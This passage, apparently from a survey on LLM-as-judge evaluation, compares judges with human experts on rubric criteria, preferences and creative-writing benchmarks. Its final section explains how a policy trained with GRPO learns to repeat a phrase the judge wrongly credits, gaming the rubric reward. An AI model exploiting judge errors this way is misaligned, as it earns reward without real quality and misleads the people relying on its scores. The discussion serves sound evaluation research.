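DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, propose comparing a judge's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with one another. The experts grade the responses without seeing the judge's scores, and the judge passes if the two levels of agreement are statistically indistinguishable. This avoids an arbitrary threshold such as 80%, which could be too easy for factual questions and impossible for questions of taste. But the test is easier to pass with less data, because a handful of labels isn't enough to tell even a poor judge from an expert. DeShong and colleagues had not yet run this stage on their own case, a coach for dental hygiene students.

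### Experts and judge models on research plans

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) recruited 25 machine learning experts to compare pairs of research plans for 100 goals taken from published papers. One plan in each pair came from a small language model and the other from the same model after training with rubric rewards. Three experts assessed each pair, at 45 minutes per assessment, for a total of 225 hours. The researchers then asked three judge models which plan was better overall and compared the models' answers with the experts' majority vote.

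| Judge model | Matched the majority | Kappa | Chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 75.3% | 0.44 | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% | 0.27 | 64% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 50.0% | 0.08 | 46% |

The last column follows from the other two. GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini have nearly equal raw agreement, but Gemini chose the trained model's plan more often, in 80% of comparisons across the full test set against 62% for GPT-5-Thinking. The experts preferred that plan in 70% of their assessments, so a judge that always picked it would have agreed with them about 70% of the time.

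With only 100 goals, the margins of error are about 9 points for agreement and 0.2 for kappa. They are too wide to show that GPT-5-Thinking is a better judge than Gemini, though both did better than Claude. (All three are old models by now.)

When qualities were judged separately, Claude matched the expert majority 78.0% of the time on which plan better addressed the requirements of the research goal, but its kappa was −0.085. Chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement, because the experts and Claude both favored the same side in most comparisons.

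All three experts agreed on only 33 of the 100 goals. They preferred the trained model's plan for 31 of these and the other plan for 2. If the experts split two to one on each of the other 67 goals, two experts picked at random would agree 55% of the time, and a single expert would match the majority, which includes their own vote, 78% of the time. These estimates are rough because an expert could also score both plans equally. They suggest that GPT-5-Thinking, which matched the majority 75.3% of the time, did so about as often as a single expert.

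### Why agreement on criteria can be lower

Goel and colleagues also had the experts and the judge models check each plan against a ten-item rubric written for its research goal. Agreement on these items was only 39–59%, with kappas between 0.10 and 0.25. GPT-5-Thinking, which had matched the experts most closely on overall preference, had the lowest raw agreement with them on the rubric items.

The disagreement was mostly in one direction. When the experts saw a violation, the judges confirmed it in 89–98% of cases. When the experts considered an item satisfied, the judges agreed in only 22–49%. The published rates for GPT-5-Thinking on the trained model's plans imply roughly these counts for every 100 items:

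| | Judge: satisfied | Judge: violated |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: satisfied | 25 | 59 |
| Experts: violated | 1 | 15 |

GPT-5-Thinking confirmed 15 of the experts' 16 violations, but it also reported 59 others that they didn't see. A judge that marked every item as violated would have confirmed all 16, so the high confirmation rate is weak evidence that GPT-5-Thinking can find real faults.

The experts and the judges seem to have applied different standards for partial success. Experts tended to accept an item if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. Under the study's automated grading scheme, a plan satisfies an item only if the relevant part breaks none of seven guidelines, which cover detail, justification and cost, among other things. The experts' standard isn't obviously better, since a vague promise to "control for confounders" would meet it. But a judge meant to stand in for these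 experts has to apply their standard.

A consistently strict judge can still rank responses correctly. If experts credit one plan with nine items and another with seven, and the judge credits them with four and two, both prefer the same plan. Random errors on single items also tend to cancel out in the total. Training with rubric rewards usually compares responses to the same prompt, so uniform strictness does little harm. But in a benchmark that reports the percentage of criteria a model satisfies, the same strictness would make the model look far worse than experts think it is.

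A judge can also apply every criterion exactly as people do and still prefer the wrong response because the rubric omits a criterion or gives one the wrong weight. Agreement on criteria tests the judge model's reading of the rubric, while agreement on preferences also tests the rubric itself.

The 75.3% figure doesn't measure either of these for a rubric judge, because the judge models made the overall choice using comparison guidelines like the ones the experts used, without the ten-item rubric. It measures how well a holistic judge with some guidance matched the experts, so it isn't evidence that rubrics make judges agree with people.

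### Testing verdicts one criterion at a time

HealthBench compared its grader, GPT-4.1, with physicians in judging whether responses met 34 criteria. Groups of physicians had agreed that these criteria were important, and one example is whether a response recommends emergency care when it is needed. The grader's overall macro-F1 was about 0.71. HealthBench also scored individual physicians against their colleagues, and GPT-4.1 did better than the average physician in five of the benchmark's seven themes.

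This is good evidence that the grader applies those criteria about as consistently as a doctor would. But a macro-F1 of 0.71 is far from perfect, so the physicians must have disagreed with one another a good deal. The comparison also covers only the shared criteria, while most of HealthBench's criteria apply to only one conversation. The result is also specific to GPT-4.1. Liu and colleagues graded their HealthBench responses with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which may apply the criteria differently.

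Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, built a test of single verdicts from 3,486 combinations of an instruction, a real model response and one criterion. Because people couldn't label that many, a panel of language models did most of the work:

1. Four judge models checked each response against its full list of criteria. The researchers discarded every criterion on which all four agreed.
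2. The four models checked each remaining criterion separately and gave reasons. Cases on which they now agreed became the easy set.
3. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, reviewed the reasons in the cases still in dispute. Where those two agreed, the case went into the hard set, and the researchers dropped the rest.

| Judge model | Balanced accuracy, easy set | Balanced accuracy, hard set |
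|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not tested | 83.0% |
| o3 | not tested | 84.8% |

GPT-4o, which many instruction-following benchmarks have used as a grader, was barely better than guessing on the hard set. But these figures aren't error rates for ordinary grading, because the researchers had removed the verdicts that were easy for all four models. The top score may also be inflated, because o3 helped write the labels.

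The labels limit what the test can measure. When two people checked a sample of 160, their verdicts matched the labels 85.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.70. A judge that agreed perfectly with those people would therefore score about 85%, close to Gemini 3 Pro's score on the hard set.

Pan and colleagues also used 506 human-labeled cases to find out when a panel of four judge models can be trusted. When all four agreed, they matched the human label 96.6% of the time. When they disagreed, a majority vote matched it in 69.5% of cases and the best single model in 79.9%. For criteria of this kind, a team could save its human reviewers' time by sending them only the cases on which the judges disagree.

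### A rubric from 70 preference pairs

In the most direct comparison of the two kinds of judge, described earlier, a rubric that Xie and colleagues derived from 70 preference pairs narrowly beat a reward model trained on 26 million. Their method, Auto-Rubric, repeatedly writes criteria and then discards most of them.

The language model Qwen3-32B reads a preference pair and proposes a rubric that would explain why people preferred one response. A judge then applies the rubric to the pair. If the judge picks the wrong response, the model revises the rubric and tries again, up to ten times. On the human-labeled data, the judge picked the preferred response in 86.1% of pairs using the first rubrics and in 95.8% after nine revisions.

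This produces many overlapping criteria, since different pairs often suggest the same ones. To select a compact set, the method converts each criterion into a vector, so that criteria with similar meanings point in similar directions, and looks for the set with the highest coding rate:

C = ½ × log det(I + EᵀE / (ε² × m))

E is the matrix whose columns are the vectors, m is the number of criteria, I is the identity matrix, and ε is a tolerance that Xie and colleagues set to 0.5. C roughly measures how much space the vectors span. A single criterion with a vector of length 1 gives C = ½ log 5, or 0.80. Adding an exact duplicate leaves C at 0.80, while adding an unrelated criterion raises it to ½ log 9, or 1.10. The method repeatedly adds whichever criterion raises C the most.

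The search processes pairs in batches of ten and stops when two batches in a row add almost nothing. It stopped after seven batches, or 70 pairs. About 60 criteria remained, which the method grouped under five headings, such as factual accuracy and compliance with the user's requirements.

From their win on RewardBench2, Xie and colleagues conclude that people's preferences are highly compressible. The other results in their paper make that conclusion harder to accept:

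| Judge | RewardBench2 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without a rubric | 74.37% |
| Qwen3-8B with a hand-written judging prompt from Arena-Hard | 78.93% |
| Qwen3-8B with principles from an earlier method | 79.73% |
| Qwen3-8B with the rubric from 70 pairs | 80.91% |
| Reward model built on Qwen3-8B | 78.20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B without a rubric | 43.80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with the rubric from 70 pairs | 45.36% |
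| Reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B | 86.50% |

Most of the winning score was there before the rubric. Qwen3-8B had already learned a great deal about good and bad answers from its own training, and the rubric added 6.54 points. That removed about a quarter of its errors, which is a real improvement for 70 labels, but the 70 pairs didn't teach the judge what the 26 million taught the reward model. A prompt that someone had written by hand, without any pairs, captured 4.56 of the 6.54 points, and it also beat the reward model. (It did much worse than the learned rubric on the original RewardBench, so the learned rubric is the more dependable of the two.)

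The Llama results are more damaging to the case for rubrics. The same rubric raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by less than two points, while a reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B scored 86.50%, higher than any judge that used Qwen3-8B. A rubric helps a model that can already judge, but training on preferences can make even a poor judge one of the best. Xie and colleagues partly concede this, describing the rubric as a multiplier of the judge model's ability rather than a substitute for it.

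Still, the reward model built on Qwen3-8B started from the same network as the judge, with the same prior knowledge, and was less accurate than the rubric even after training on 26 million pairs. For someone who has a capable judge model and few labels, the rubric was the better choice. It took more computation to run, because the judge reasoned about each item and voted ten times, whereas a reward model needs a single pass. Repeated voting raised accuracy with and without the rubric, so it may account for some of the rubric's 2.7-point lead.

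The lead doesn't seem to depend on a lucky choice of pairs, because five runs with different samples averaged 80.81%, with a standard deviation of 0.38 points. The gains varied by category, though. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the rubric added 25 points on a group of ambiguous cases called Ties and 10 on safety, but less than one on mathematics.

### Human-written and generated rubrics

Auto-Rubric learns from human choices, but many systems have a language model write the rubric from the prompt alone. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much worse judges perform with such rubrics than with human-written ones. They took 1,147 preference pairs from existing datasets. For each pair, two human annotators independently wrote a rubric from the prompt, without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged the two into one, usually with four to six yes-or-no checks.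 Judge models then chose between the two responses using no rubric, a rubric they had generated themselves, or the human one.

Judges with generated rubrics reached about 58% accuracy, and human rubrics raised accuracy by about 27 points. More computation at judging time kept improving results with human rubrics but soon stopped helping with generated ones, so the problem lay in the generated criteria rather than in the amount of computation used to apply them. According to Zhang and colleagues, models list explicit instructions well enough but miss implicit requirements. For example, a walking tour for elderly visitors needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if the request doesn't mention them.

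To compare rubrics directly, they count how many human criteria the generated rubric includes and how many generated criteria match nothing in the human one. For example, a generated rubric for the wine stain might have five criteria, three of which each match a different one of the four human criteria. Its recall would be 3/4, and 2/5 of its criteria would count as hallucinated. An unmatched criterion isn't necessarily wrong, since the annotators may have overlooked something.

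The trained reward models in the study scored no better than about 50%. This is limited evidence against reward models, because Zhang and colleagues selected pairs that would mislead a superficial judge. In many of them, the response people rejected was at least one and a half times as long, better formatted or more confident. A judge with even a mild preference for length would do worse on these pairs than on ordinary ones. The test also left out the strong recent reward models from Xie and colleagues' comparison. The 27-point gap between rubrics is sounder evidence, because the judges and the pairs were the same in both conditions. But the gap is probably smaller for everyday requests, since a careful human rubric should help most on hard pairs that depend on an unstated requirement.

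Llama-3.1-405B also lost accuracy with its own rubrics, as Shen and colleagues found with GPT-4o. Its accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 57.4% to 41.5% when it wrote criteria from the prompt alone. The annotators for RubricBench also wrote their rubrics without seeing any responses, but those rubrics worked well, so it must be possible to write good criteria in advance if the writer understands what the request involves.

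A language model can get that understanding from a source. Goel and colleagues used a language model to extract rubrics from published research papers, and their experts rated 84% of the items as at least necessary for a good plan. But that rating doesn't measure omissions from the rubrics, which Zhang and colleagues found to be the most serious fault.

*Rubricon* (2026), a system for generating and refining rubrics, scores the same responses with generated and expert rubrics and computes the rank correlation between the scores. Human-written rubrics are not always good, and *Rubricon* left out many candidate datasets after a reading of many of the expert rubrics in each. A high correlation with an expert's rubric is also only indirect evidence of agreement with people, because both rubrics could omit the same thing.

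### What rubrics do for human markers

Teachers and examiners have studied the same question for much longer. Jonsson and Svingby (2007), in *The Use of Scoring Rubrics*, reviewed 75 studies and concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially when they have a separate score for each quality, are specific to the topic, and come with worked examples or training for the markers. Reddy and Andrade (2010), reviewing research in higher education, also found that rubrics tend to lead markers to interpret students' work in the same way, but called for more rigorous studies.

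These findings fit the evidence on judge models fairly well. Criteria written for a specific prompt outperform generic ones, and a judge model given no examples is like an untrained marker who has read the rubric once.

Jonsson and Svingby were less positive about validity, which is whether scores reflect the quality they are supposed to measure. They concluded that a rubric alone doesn't make an assessment valid. For example, two teachers who award one point per paragraph will agree on every essay's score, but learn almost nothing about which essay is best. A more precise rubric can raise agreement by replacing a hard question, such as whether an argument is convincing, with an easy one, such as whether it cites three sources.

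Rezaei and Lovorn (2010) wrote two answers to a social science question for human markers to grade. One was in polished prose but didn't fully answer the question, and the other answered every part of it but contained many spelling and grammar errors. Markers were strongly influenced by the quality of the writing rather than the content, even when they used a rubric. A judge model that agreed perfectly with those markers would have a kappa of 1 but would share their fault.

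More ratings of the same kind can't reveal such a fault, because the new raters may share it, so the evidence has to come from outside the ratings. For example, someone could test advice about removing a wine stain by trying it on a stained shirt. Goel and colleagues note that the ideal test of a research plan would be to carry it out and examine the results, which is rarely practical, so they relied on expert opinion instead.

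## Agreement on subjective qualities such as style and creativity

A quality is subjective when competent raters can disagree about it without either being wrong. For example, one rater may find a poem moving and another may not, and both can be right about how it affects them. So when a judge disagrees with a rater about a subjective quality, the judge may not have made a mistake, and its rating may match those of other equally competent people.

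### Noise, unclear instructions and taste

Raters disagree about creative work for three reasons. Some disagreement is noise, where a tired or nearly indifferent rater would have chosen differently the next day. Some comes from unclear instructions, as when one rater takes "creative" to mean an original idea and another takes it to mean vivid language. The rest comes from differences in taste, which remain even when careful raters answer the same question.

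Asking people to repeat their judgments helps to separate noise from the others. Suppose raters choose between the same two stories a month apart and make the same choice 85% of the time. If their tastes were identical and only noise divided them, two different raters would also agree 85% of the time. Suppose they agree only 65% of the time. If s is the share of pairs on which their tastes are opposed, then

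0.65 = (1 − s) × 0.85 + s × 0.15

which gives s = 0.29. On more than a quarter of the pairs, they want different things or have understood the question differently. Rewriting the instructions and repeating the test shows how much of that was misunderstanding.

Judges may disagree with human raters because the raters follow conventions that the rubric doesn't state. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared judges with human raters on several written scales. The judges agreed most closely with the raters where a score level described something visible in the text. They differed more, mostly in the same direction, where a level's meaning seemed to depend on a convention among the raters, such as marking an essay by an English learner against other learners' essays. The data also fit other explanations, such as a general tendency to avoid top marks. Rewording a criterion won't help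 if the person rewording it doesn't know the convention, which may be why Han and Kim got judges to agree more with one another but not with experts.

### What agreement with the average rater means

Suppose 60% of readers always prefer plain prose and 40% always prefer ornate prose. A judge that always picks the plain version agrees with the majority on every pair, but agrees with a randomly chosen reader only 60% of the time. No judge that gives every reader the same verdict can do better than that. An accuracy of 60% might therefore mean that a judge does poorly on questions with a right answer, or that it predicts the majority's taste perfectly.

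Average scores also hide divisions among readers. If half the readers give an experimental poem 9 out of 10 and the other half give it 3, its average is 6. A conventional poem that everyone rates 6.5 ranks higher, although half the readers much prefer the experimental one.

Majority preferences may not even form a ranking. Take three groups of readers of equal size and three endings for a story:

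| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Comic | Sad | Open |
| Group 2 | Sad | Open | Comic |
| Group 3 | Open | Comic | Sad |

Suppose two thirds of readers prefer a comic ending to a sad one, two thirds prefer the sad ending to an open one, and two thirds prefer the open ending to the comic one. Any judge that gives each ending a single score, whether from a rubric or a reward model, must then disagree with the majority on at least one pair.

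### Writing pairs with the errors removed

*Beyond Correctness* (2026, first released in October 2025) tries to test judges on taste alone. Its test set, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese, in eight genres: functional documents, promotional writing, non-fiction, fiction, humor, poetry, scripts and role-play. One request is for a poem about a broken refrigerator now used as a cupboard in a grandmother's kitchen.

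Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every request. An automated filter discarded about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the request. Trained annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 3 meant creative enough to publish, 2 competent but predictable, and 1 formulaic. The test included a pair of responses if at least two of three annotators preferred the same one, the scores differed by at least a point, and the responses didn't differ too much in length.

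These are some of the results in the January 2026 version, as the share of pairs in which a judge chose the response that the annotators preferred:

| Kind of judge | Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | RM-Mistral-7B | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Reward model | Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Reward model | Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| Reward model | AceMath-7B | 46.8% | 53.5% |
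| Generative reward model | RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| Generative reward model | RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| Generative reward model | RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| Prompted judge | Doubao-1.5-Pro | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| Prompted judge | Claude 4 Opus | 61.0% | 56.0% |
| Prompted judge | OpenAI o3 | 48.1% | 42.0% |

The four reward models average 52.7%, and all 14 prompted judges average 53.9%. The paper contrasts these figures with 81.8% for generative reward models, but that is the score of the best of three such models in its better language. The three average 64.6% over both languages. That is still higher than the other two groups, but one of the three was hardly better than the ordinary reward models, so writing out reasons can't be enough by itself.

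The 52.7% average is also somewhat unreliable. AceMath was built to judge mathematics, and its English results match Skywork-Gemma's to the decimal place in seven of the eight genres, which suggests a copying error. Leaving out both models' English results raises the average to 54.7%, so the finding mostly holds. But the paper's claim that these reward models do no better than chance is wrong for RM-Mistral, which scored 62.6% on 1,200 English pairs, with a margin of error of about 3 points.

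The pairs also differ in measurable ways. The preferred English responses average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840 (the medians are closer, at 962 and 792). The annotators' guidelines also covered accuracy, structure and whether the response followed the request. A judge that only favored long, tidy answers should have benefited from these differences, which makes the poor results more surprising.

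The paper emphasizes how inconsistent the judges are across genres. On Chinese poetry, AceMath scored 18.2% and Skywork-Gemma 81.8%. However, those percentages correspond to 2 and 9 correct answers out of 11, and nearly every other Chinese poetry score is also a multiple of one eleventh. A sample that small can't show much about how well a judge evaluates poetry.

Some judges agreed with the annotators less often than random choice would. OpenAI's o3 agreed with them on 42.0% of the 600 Chinese pairs, and random choice would almost never score that low. On English scripts, 13 of the 14 prompted judges scored below 50%. These judges were probably detecting a real difference between the responses but preferring the one the annotators rejected. The annotators had guidelines for each genre, which for scripts covered stage directions, props and sound effects, whereas the judges' instructions mentioned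 only creativity, style and emotional resonance. The low scores may be partly due to this difference in instructions.

Reward models do better on more ordinary writing. *Open Rubric System* (2026) used 1,000 writing requests from real users, each with responses from two models. Two Skywork reward models, perhaps different versions from those above but with the same base models, picked the preferred response in 77.7% and 66.5% of pairs. Reward models may rely on spotting obvious faults, which ordinary pairs still contain, and the annotators of WritingPreferenceBench may also have had standards that other readers don't share.

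### Stories ranked by Reddit users

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) reports a much more favorable result for reward models. Its stories come from a Reddit forum where users answer writing prompts and vote for the stories they like. The test set has 2,480 pairs of stories, all from 2023 or later, and the training set has 43,827 earlier pairs. The more popular story in each pair was posted later than the other, so it didn't get more votes by being up longer. The researchers also removed pairs until the longer story was no more likely to win than the shorter one.

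| Judge | Agreement with the votes |
|---|---|
| Reward model, trained on the Reddit pairs | 78% |
| Generative reward model, trained to name the winner without reasons | about 78% |
| Generative reward model, trained to give reasons first | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 73.1% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 58.1% |

Cleaning the data mattered a great deal. A small reward model trained on many more pairs, without the control for posting time, leveled off at 65%. Without the control for length, it reached 70% and usually preferred the longer story.

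In *UniCreative*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that first writes criteria and then picks the better response under them. For a blessing at a friend's daughter's wedding, the criteria were emotional resonance, originality, brevity, fit with the occasion and beauty of language, each with a description of weak and strong work. After training on the LitBench pairs and a smaller set of Chinese greetings, the judge built on Qwen3-8B reached 80.7% on LitBench.

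The table reports this result as agreement with commercial language models, but Fein and colleagues measured its baseline figures, including Claude's 73.1%, against Reddit votes, so the 80.7% is probably agreement with the votes too. The same model without the training scored 68.8%. The trained version gained both the preference data and the criteria, so the 12-point rise doesn't show how much the criteria contributed. The 2.7-point lead over LitBench's reward model could come from the criteria or from the newer underlying language model.

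### Whether similar training data explains the conflict

The reward models in LitBench and UniCreative were trained on thousands of votes by the same community that supplied the test, while those in *Beyond Correctness* were ready-made. That difference clearly affects agreement. On LitBench, a prompted Llama judge scored 58.1%, while a Llama reward model of about the same size, trained on the Reddit pairs, scored 78%.

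*CSPF* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward model, Skywork-V2-8B, on ordinary users' votes from Chatbot Arena. The model agreed with 60.4% of the votes before further training on votes from that source and 66.3% afterward. The gain did not carry over to a separate collection of human preferences, where its accuracy went from 60.2% to 59.8%. Two small trained rubric judges agreed with 58.3% and 56.2% of the Arena votes, less than the original reward model.

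But training can't explain the whole conflict, because two prompted judges were tested on both writing benchmarks without special training for either. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 70.0% on LitBench and 56.6% on the English half of WritingPreferenceBench, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.0% and 49.3%. Differences between the benchmarks must account for much of that drop. LitBench compares stories written by people, using votes from a large audience, while WritingPreferenceBench compares texts written by language models, using scores from a few trained annotators. Running LitBench's reward model on WritingPreferenceBench would show how much of its accuracy carries over.

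Fein and colleagues also tested their reward model on new stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst of each 64. When 46 crowd workers compared these pairs, they chose the reward model's favorite 57% of the time and the other story 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. The 57% can't be compared directly with the 78%, because it counts individual choices, while the 78% measures agreement with a community's combined votes. The 57% is consistent with a small majority of workers preferring the favorite in every pair, but also with workers being nearly unanimous on each pair and rejecting the favorite on about four prompts in ten.

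### Reasons are different from rubrics

It would be easy to read the 81.8% and the 80.7% as victories for rubrics. The judges differ in two respects that this reading runs together:

| Judge | Writes out reasons | Written criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models in both studies | No | None |
| LitBench's generative reward model, 72% version | Yes | None fixed beforehand |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet on LitBench | Yes | At most a short list of qualities in the prompt |
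| Prompted judges in *Beyond Correctness* | Yes | Three qualities named in the prompt |
| RM-R1 | Yes | The judge writes its own |
| UniCreative's judge | Not necessarily | A trained model writes them for each request |

None of them used a rubric that a person had written or checked beforehand. The model in *RM-R1* (2025) generates its criteria along with its reasoning. UniCreative's criteria exist before the comparison, so someone could in principle edit them. Fein and colleagues tried six prompts for each family of models and kept the most accurate. Some prompts listed qualities such as imagery and tension, and others only asked which story was better, but the judge always gave a single overall verdict.

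Reasoning without a rubric has generally not helped models judge creative writing. Asking for reasons lowered the accuracy of LitBench's generative reward model, and the reasoning models in *Beyond Correctness* did no better than the others. For image judging, *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) found that adding a rubric to the prompt raised one judge's average from 71.7% to 74.8%, while asking for step-by-step reasoning did not consistently help.

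*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) provides a better test of rubrics on WritingPreferenceBench. Its system, Rubric-ARM, trains one model to write a rubric and another to apply it. It scored 63.2%, compared with 61.0% for Claude 4 Opus without a rubric. The baseline figures match the English results in *Beyond Correctness*, where RM-Mistral, a reward model that gives no reasons, scored 62.6%. These results suggest that generated rubrics have hardly any advantage in judging creative writing, and RM-R1's 81.8% remains unexplained.

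### How developers and judges weigh code

Taste matters in code too, since two programs can both work and a developer will still prefer one of them. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, looked for the criteria behind such choices. They used about 500 comparisons in each of three settings: completing code as the developer types, editing a selected passage on instruction, and answering questions in a chat. In each setting they extracted criteria as follows:

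1. A language model read batches of response pairs and described how the two responses differed. Human annotators also reviewed examples and proposed criteria, and a model merged the two lists.
2. For each pair, a language model marked which response satisfied each criterion better, or recorded a tie.
3. The researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted the developers' choices from these marks, and another for each judge.

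With s₁, s₂ and so on for the marks (−1 for the first response, 1 for the second, 0 for a tie), the regression is

P(second response chosen) = sigmoid(b₀ + b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + …)

A judge gives a criterion too much weight if its coefficient for that criterion is higher than the developers', and too little if it is lower. The coefficients differed significantly for eight criteria across the three settings. In chats, judges favored long explanations, while developers preferred shorter ones and gave more weight to details specific to their problem. In completions and edits, judges undervalued code that makes its steps explicit.

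In one example, a function had to count, for each day, how many days in a row a stock price had stayed at or below that day's level. The developer chose the version that set the first day's answer explicitly. Of the eight judges whose verdicts didn't depend on the order of the responses, five preferred the version that left that answer implicit.

| | Completion | Editing | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
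| Best language-model judge, consistent verdicts only | 68.1% | 56.1% | 67.4% |
| Reward model GRM-Gemma-2B | 60.8% | 45.8% | 53.4% |
| Reward model PairRM | 50.6% | 47.0% | 51.8% |
| Majority of human annotators, 30 examples | 83.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |

The first row overstates the language models' accuracy because it leaves out every pair on which the judge reversed its verdict when the responses were swapped. The judge that scored highest on chat was consistent on only about 36% of pairs. The two reward models give the same verdict in either order. If each reversal counts as half a correct answer, the best judge of completions, Claude Sonnet 4, falls to about 65%, which is still ahead of both reward models. Both reward models are very small, so this comparison is weak evidence about stronger ones.

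Even human annotators often disagreed with the developer, especially about edits, though 30 examples leave a wide margin of error. Some of the disagreement may come from missing context rather than taste or noise, because the developer knows the rest of the project and the team's habits, while the annotators see only an extract.

The study is encouraging for rubrics in one respect, because many of the differences between judges and developers can be described as specific criteria. Of the 16 broad themes that Mittal and colleagues found, 11 match standard measures of software quality, such as clarity and error handling. A team that learns its judge overvalues explanation can reduce the weight given to it. Mittal and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether this improves the judge's agreement with developers. The coefficients show only which criteria correlate with a choice, and a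 language model assigned the scores.

### Preferences that resist criteria

The argument that some preferences can't be put into criteria has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that people can recognize good writing without being able to say what makes it good. A poem about the grandmother's refrigerator could satisfy a rubric by opening with the refrigerator's sound and smell, including a metaphor and mentioning the old shopping list on its door, and still move no one. Adding "the poem is moving" to the rubric would cover the missing quality, but whether the poem met that criterion would then depend on the judge model's own taste.

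In the strong version, no list of separate qualities would be enough, because their value depends on how they combine. Suppose readers like a eulogy that is only solemn or only funny, but dislike one that is both or neither. A rubric that adds points for solemnity to points for humor can't capture this preference. The two good eulogies have the same combined score as the two bad ones, so they can't both score higher than both bad ones. A third criterion, that the eulogy keeps to one strong tone, would solve the problem. But someone has to notice the pattern first, and good writing may depend on many such combinations.

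Psychologists have tested whether putting reasons into words can make people's preferences worse. In a 1991 experiment, Wilson and Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters had ranked for a consumer magazine. Students who simply rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.55. Among students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, the average correlation was 0.11. In a second experiment, students who analyzed their reasons before choosing college courses were less likely to pick the courses that earlier students had rated highly. Wilson and Schooler suggest that people think of reasons that are plausible and easy to state, then change their preferences to fit those reasons.

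The jam experiment is a warning for anyone who writes a rubric by asking raters to explain their judgments. But it was small, and moving away from the experts isn't necessarily a mistake in matters of taste. The experts had also assessed particular qualities of the jams, so training may let people use criteria without losing their judgment. Research in this area also needs care because a related claim, that people make better complex choices after a distraction than after deliberate thought, failed a large replication by Nieuwenstein and colleagues in 2015.

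The model's drop from 78% to 72% in LitBench resembles this effect but may have a different cause. The reasons in its training data came from GPT-4.1, which was itself only 70.2% accurate, so the model may have lost accuracy because it learned poor reasons, rather than because it had to give reasons at all.

### Partial rubrics and separate rubrics

A rubric can help without covering everything that people value. Suppose its criteria separate the responses in 40% of pairs and favor the one people prefer in 90% of those, and the judge picks at random in the rest. The judge's accuracy is then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 66%, which would beat most of the judges in *Beyond Correctness*. In LitBench, the prompted judges' verdicts were more often correct when their explanations discussed the plot. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that some useful criteria for stories can be written down.

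Criteria that are easy to check can decide comparisons that should depend on other qualities. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three students of Korean language and literature graded 24 essays by language models and 6 by school students, using a 100-point rubric with 16 criteria. The models' essays scored 18.35 points higher on average, mainly because of formal features and organization. But the school students' essays had the highest or equal highest averages for natural phrasing and both creativity criteria, which the total scores don't show. The graders agreed only weakly on those three criteria, so even a detailed rubric hadn't given them a common standard.

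Reporting the subjective criteria separately would avoid that conclusion. A team can also leave them out of the total when raters disagree on them, or treat the two responses as tied and ask a person to choose.

When raters fall into groups with different tastes, a single rubric may be the wrong goal. If readers split 60 to 40 over plain and ornate prose, two rubrics could satisfy everyone, provided the system knows which group each reader belongs to. Separate reward models can also do this, as Sodhi and colleagues' study of two populations shows, but each model needs preference data from its own group. Adapting a rubric only requires changing its text, and people can compare the two versions line by line. Fein and colleagues used a simple form of this when they told some judges to predict Reddit votes and listed what Reddit users tend to like, including clever twists.

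Separate rubrics require someone to decide which groups get one. Fein and colleagues warn that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and educated, and the English labels in *Beyond Correctness* come from four people. A judge that agrees closely with either group reflects that group's preferences. Someone writing a eulogy for a family in Lagos may want a judge that rewards different qualities, which neither group's labels would identify.

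## What happens when a model is trained against each judge

Researchers measure a judge's agreement with people on a fixed set of responses, but training changes what the policy writes. Suppose a judge model mistakes the phrase "follow the care label" for a warning against tumble-drying. If 2 of 100 test responses contain the phrase but no warning, the mistake lowers agreement on that criterion by two percentage points. During training, the phrase earns the policy 3 rubric points, so the policy writes it more often. Once every response has the phrase and none has the warning, the judge is wrong about that criterion every time, even though neither the judge model nor the rubric has changed.

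Most training on rubric rewards uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and each response gets an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose two of four responses about the wine stain give only the blotting advice and score 0.50 each, while the other two add the drying warning and score 0.80 each. The average is 0.65, so the two weaker responses should become less likely. If one of them mentions the care label and the judge wrongly credits it with the drying warning, its reward rises to 0.80 and the average to 0.725. Its advantage is now positive, so the policy learns to write more responses like it.

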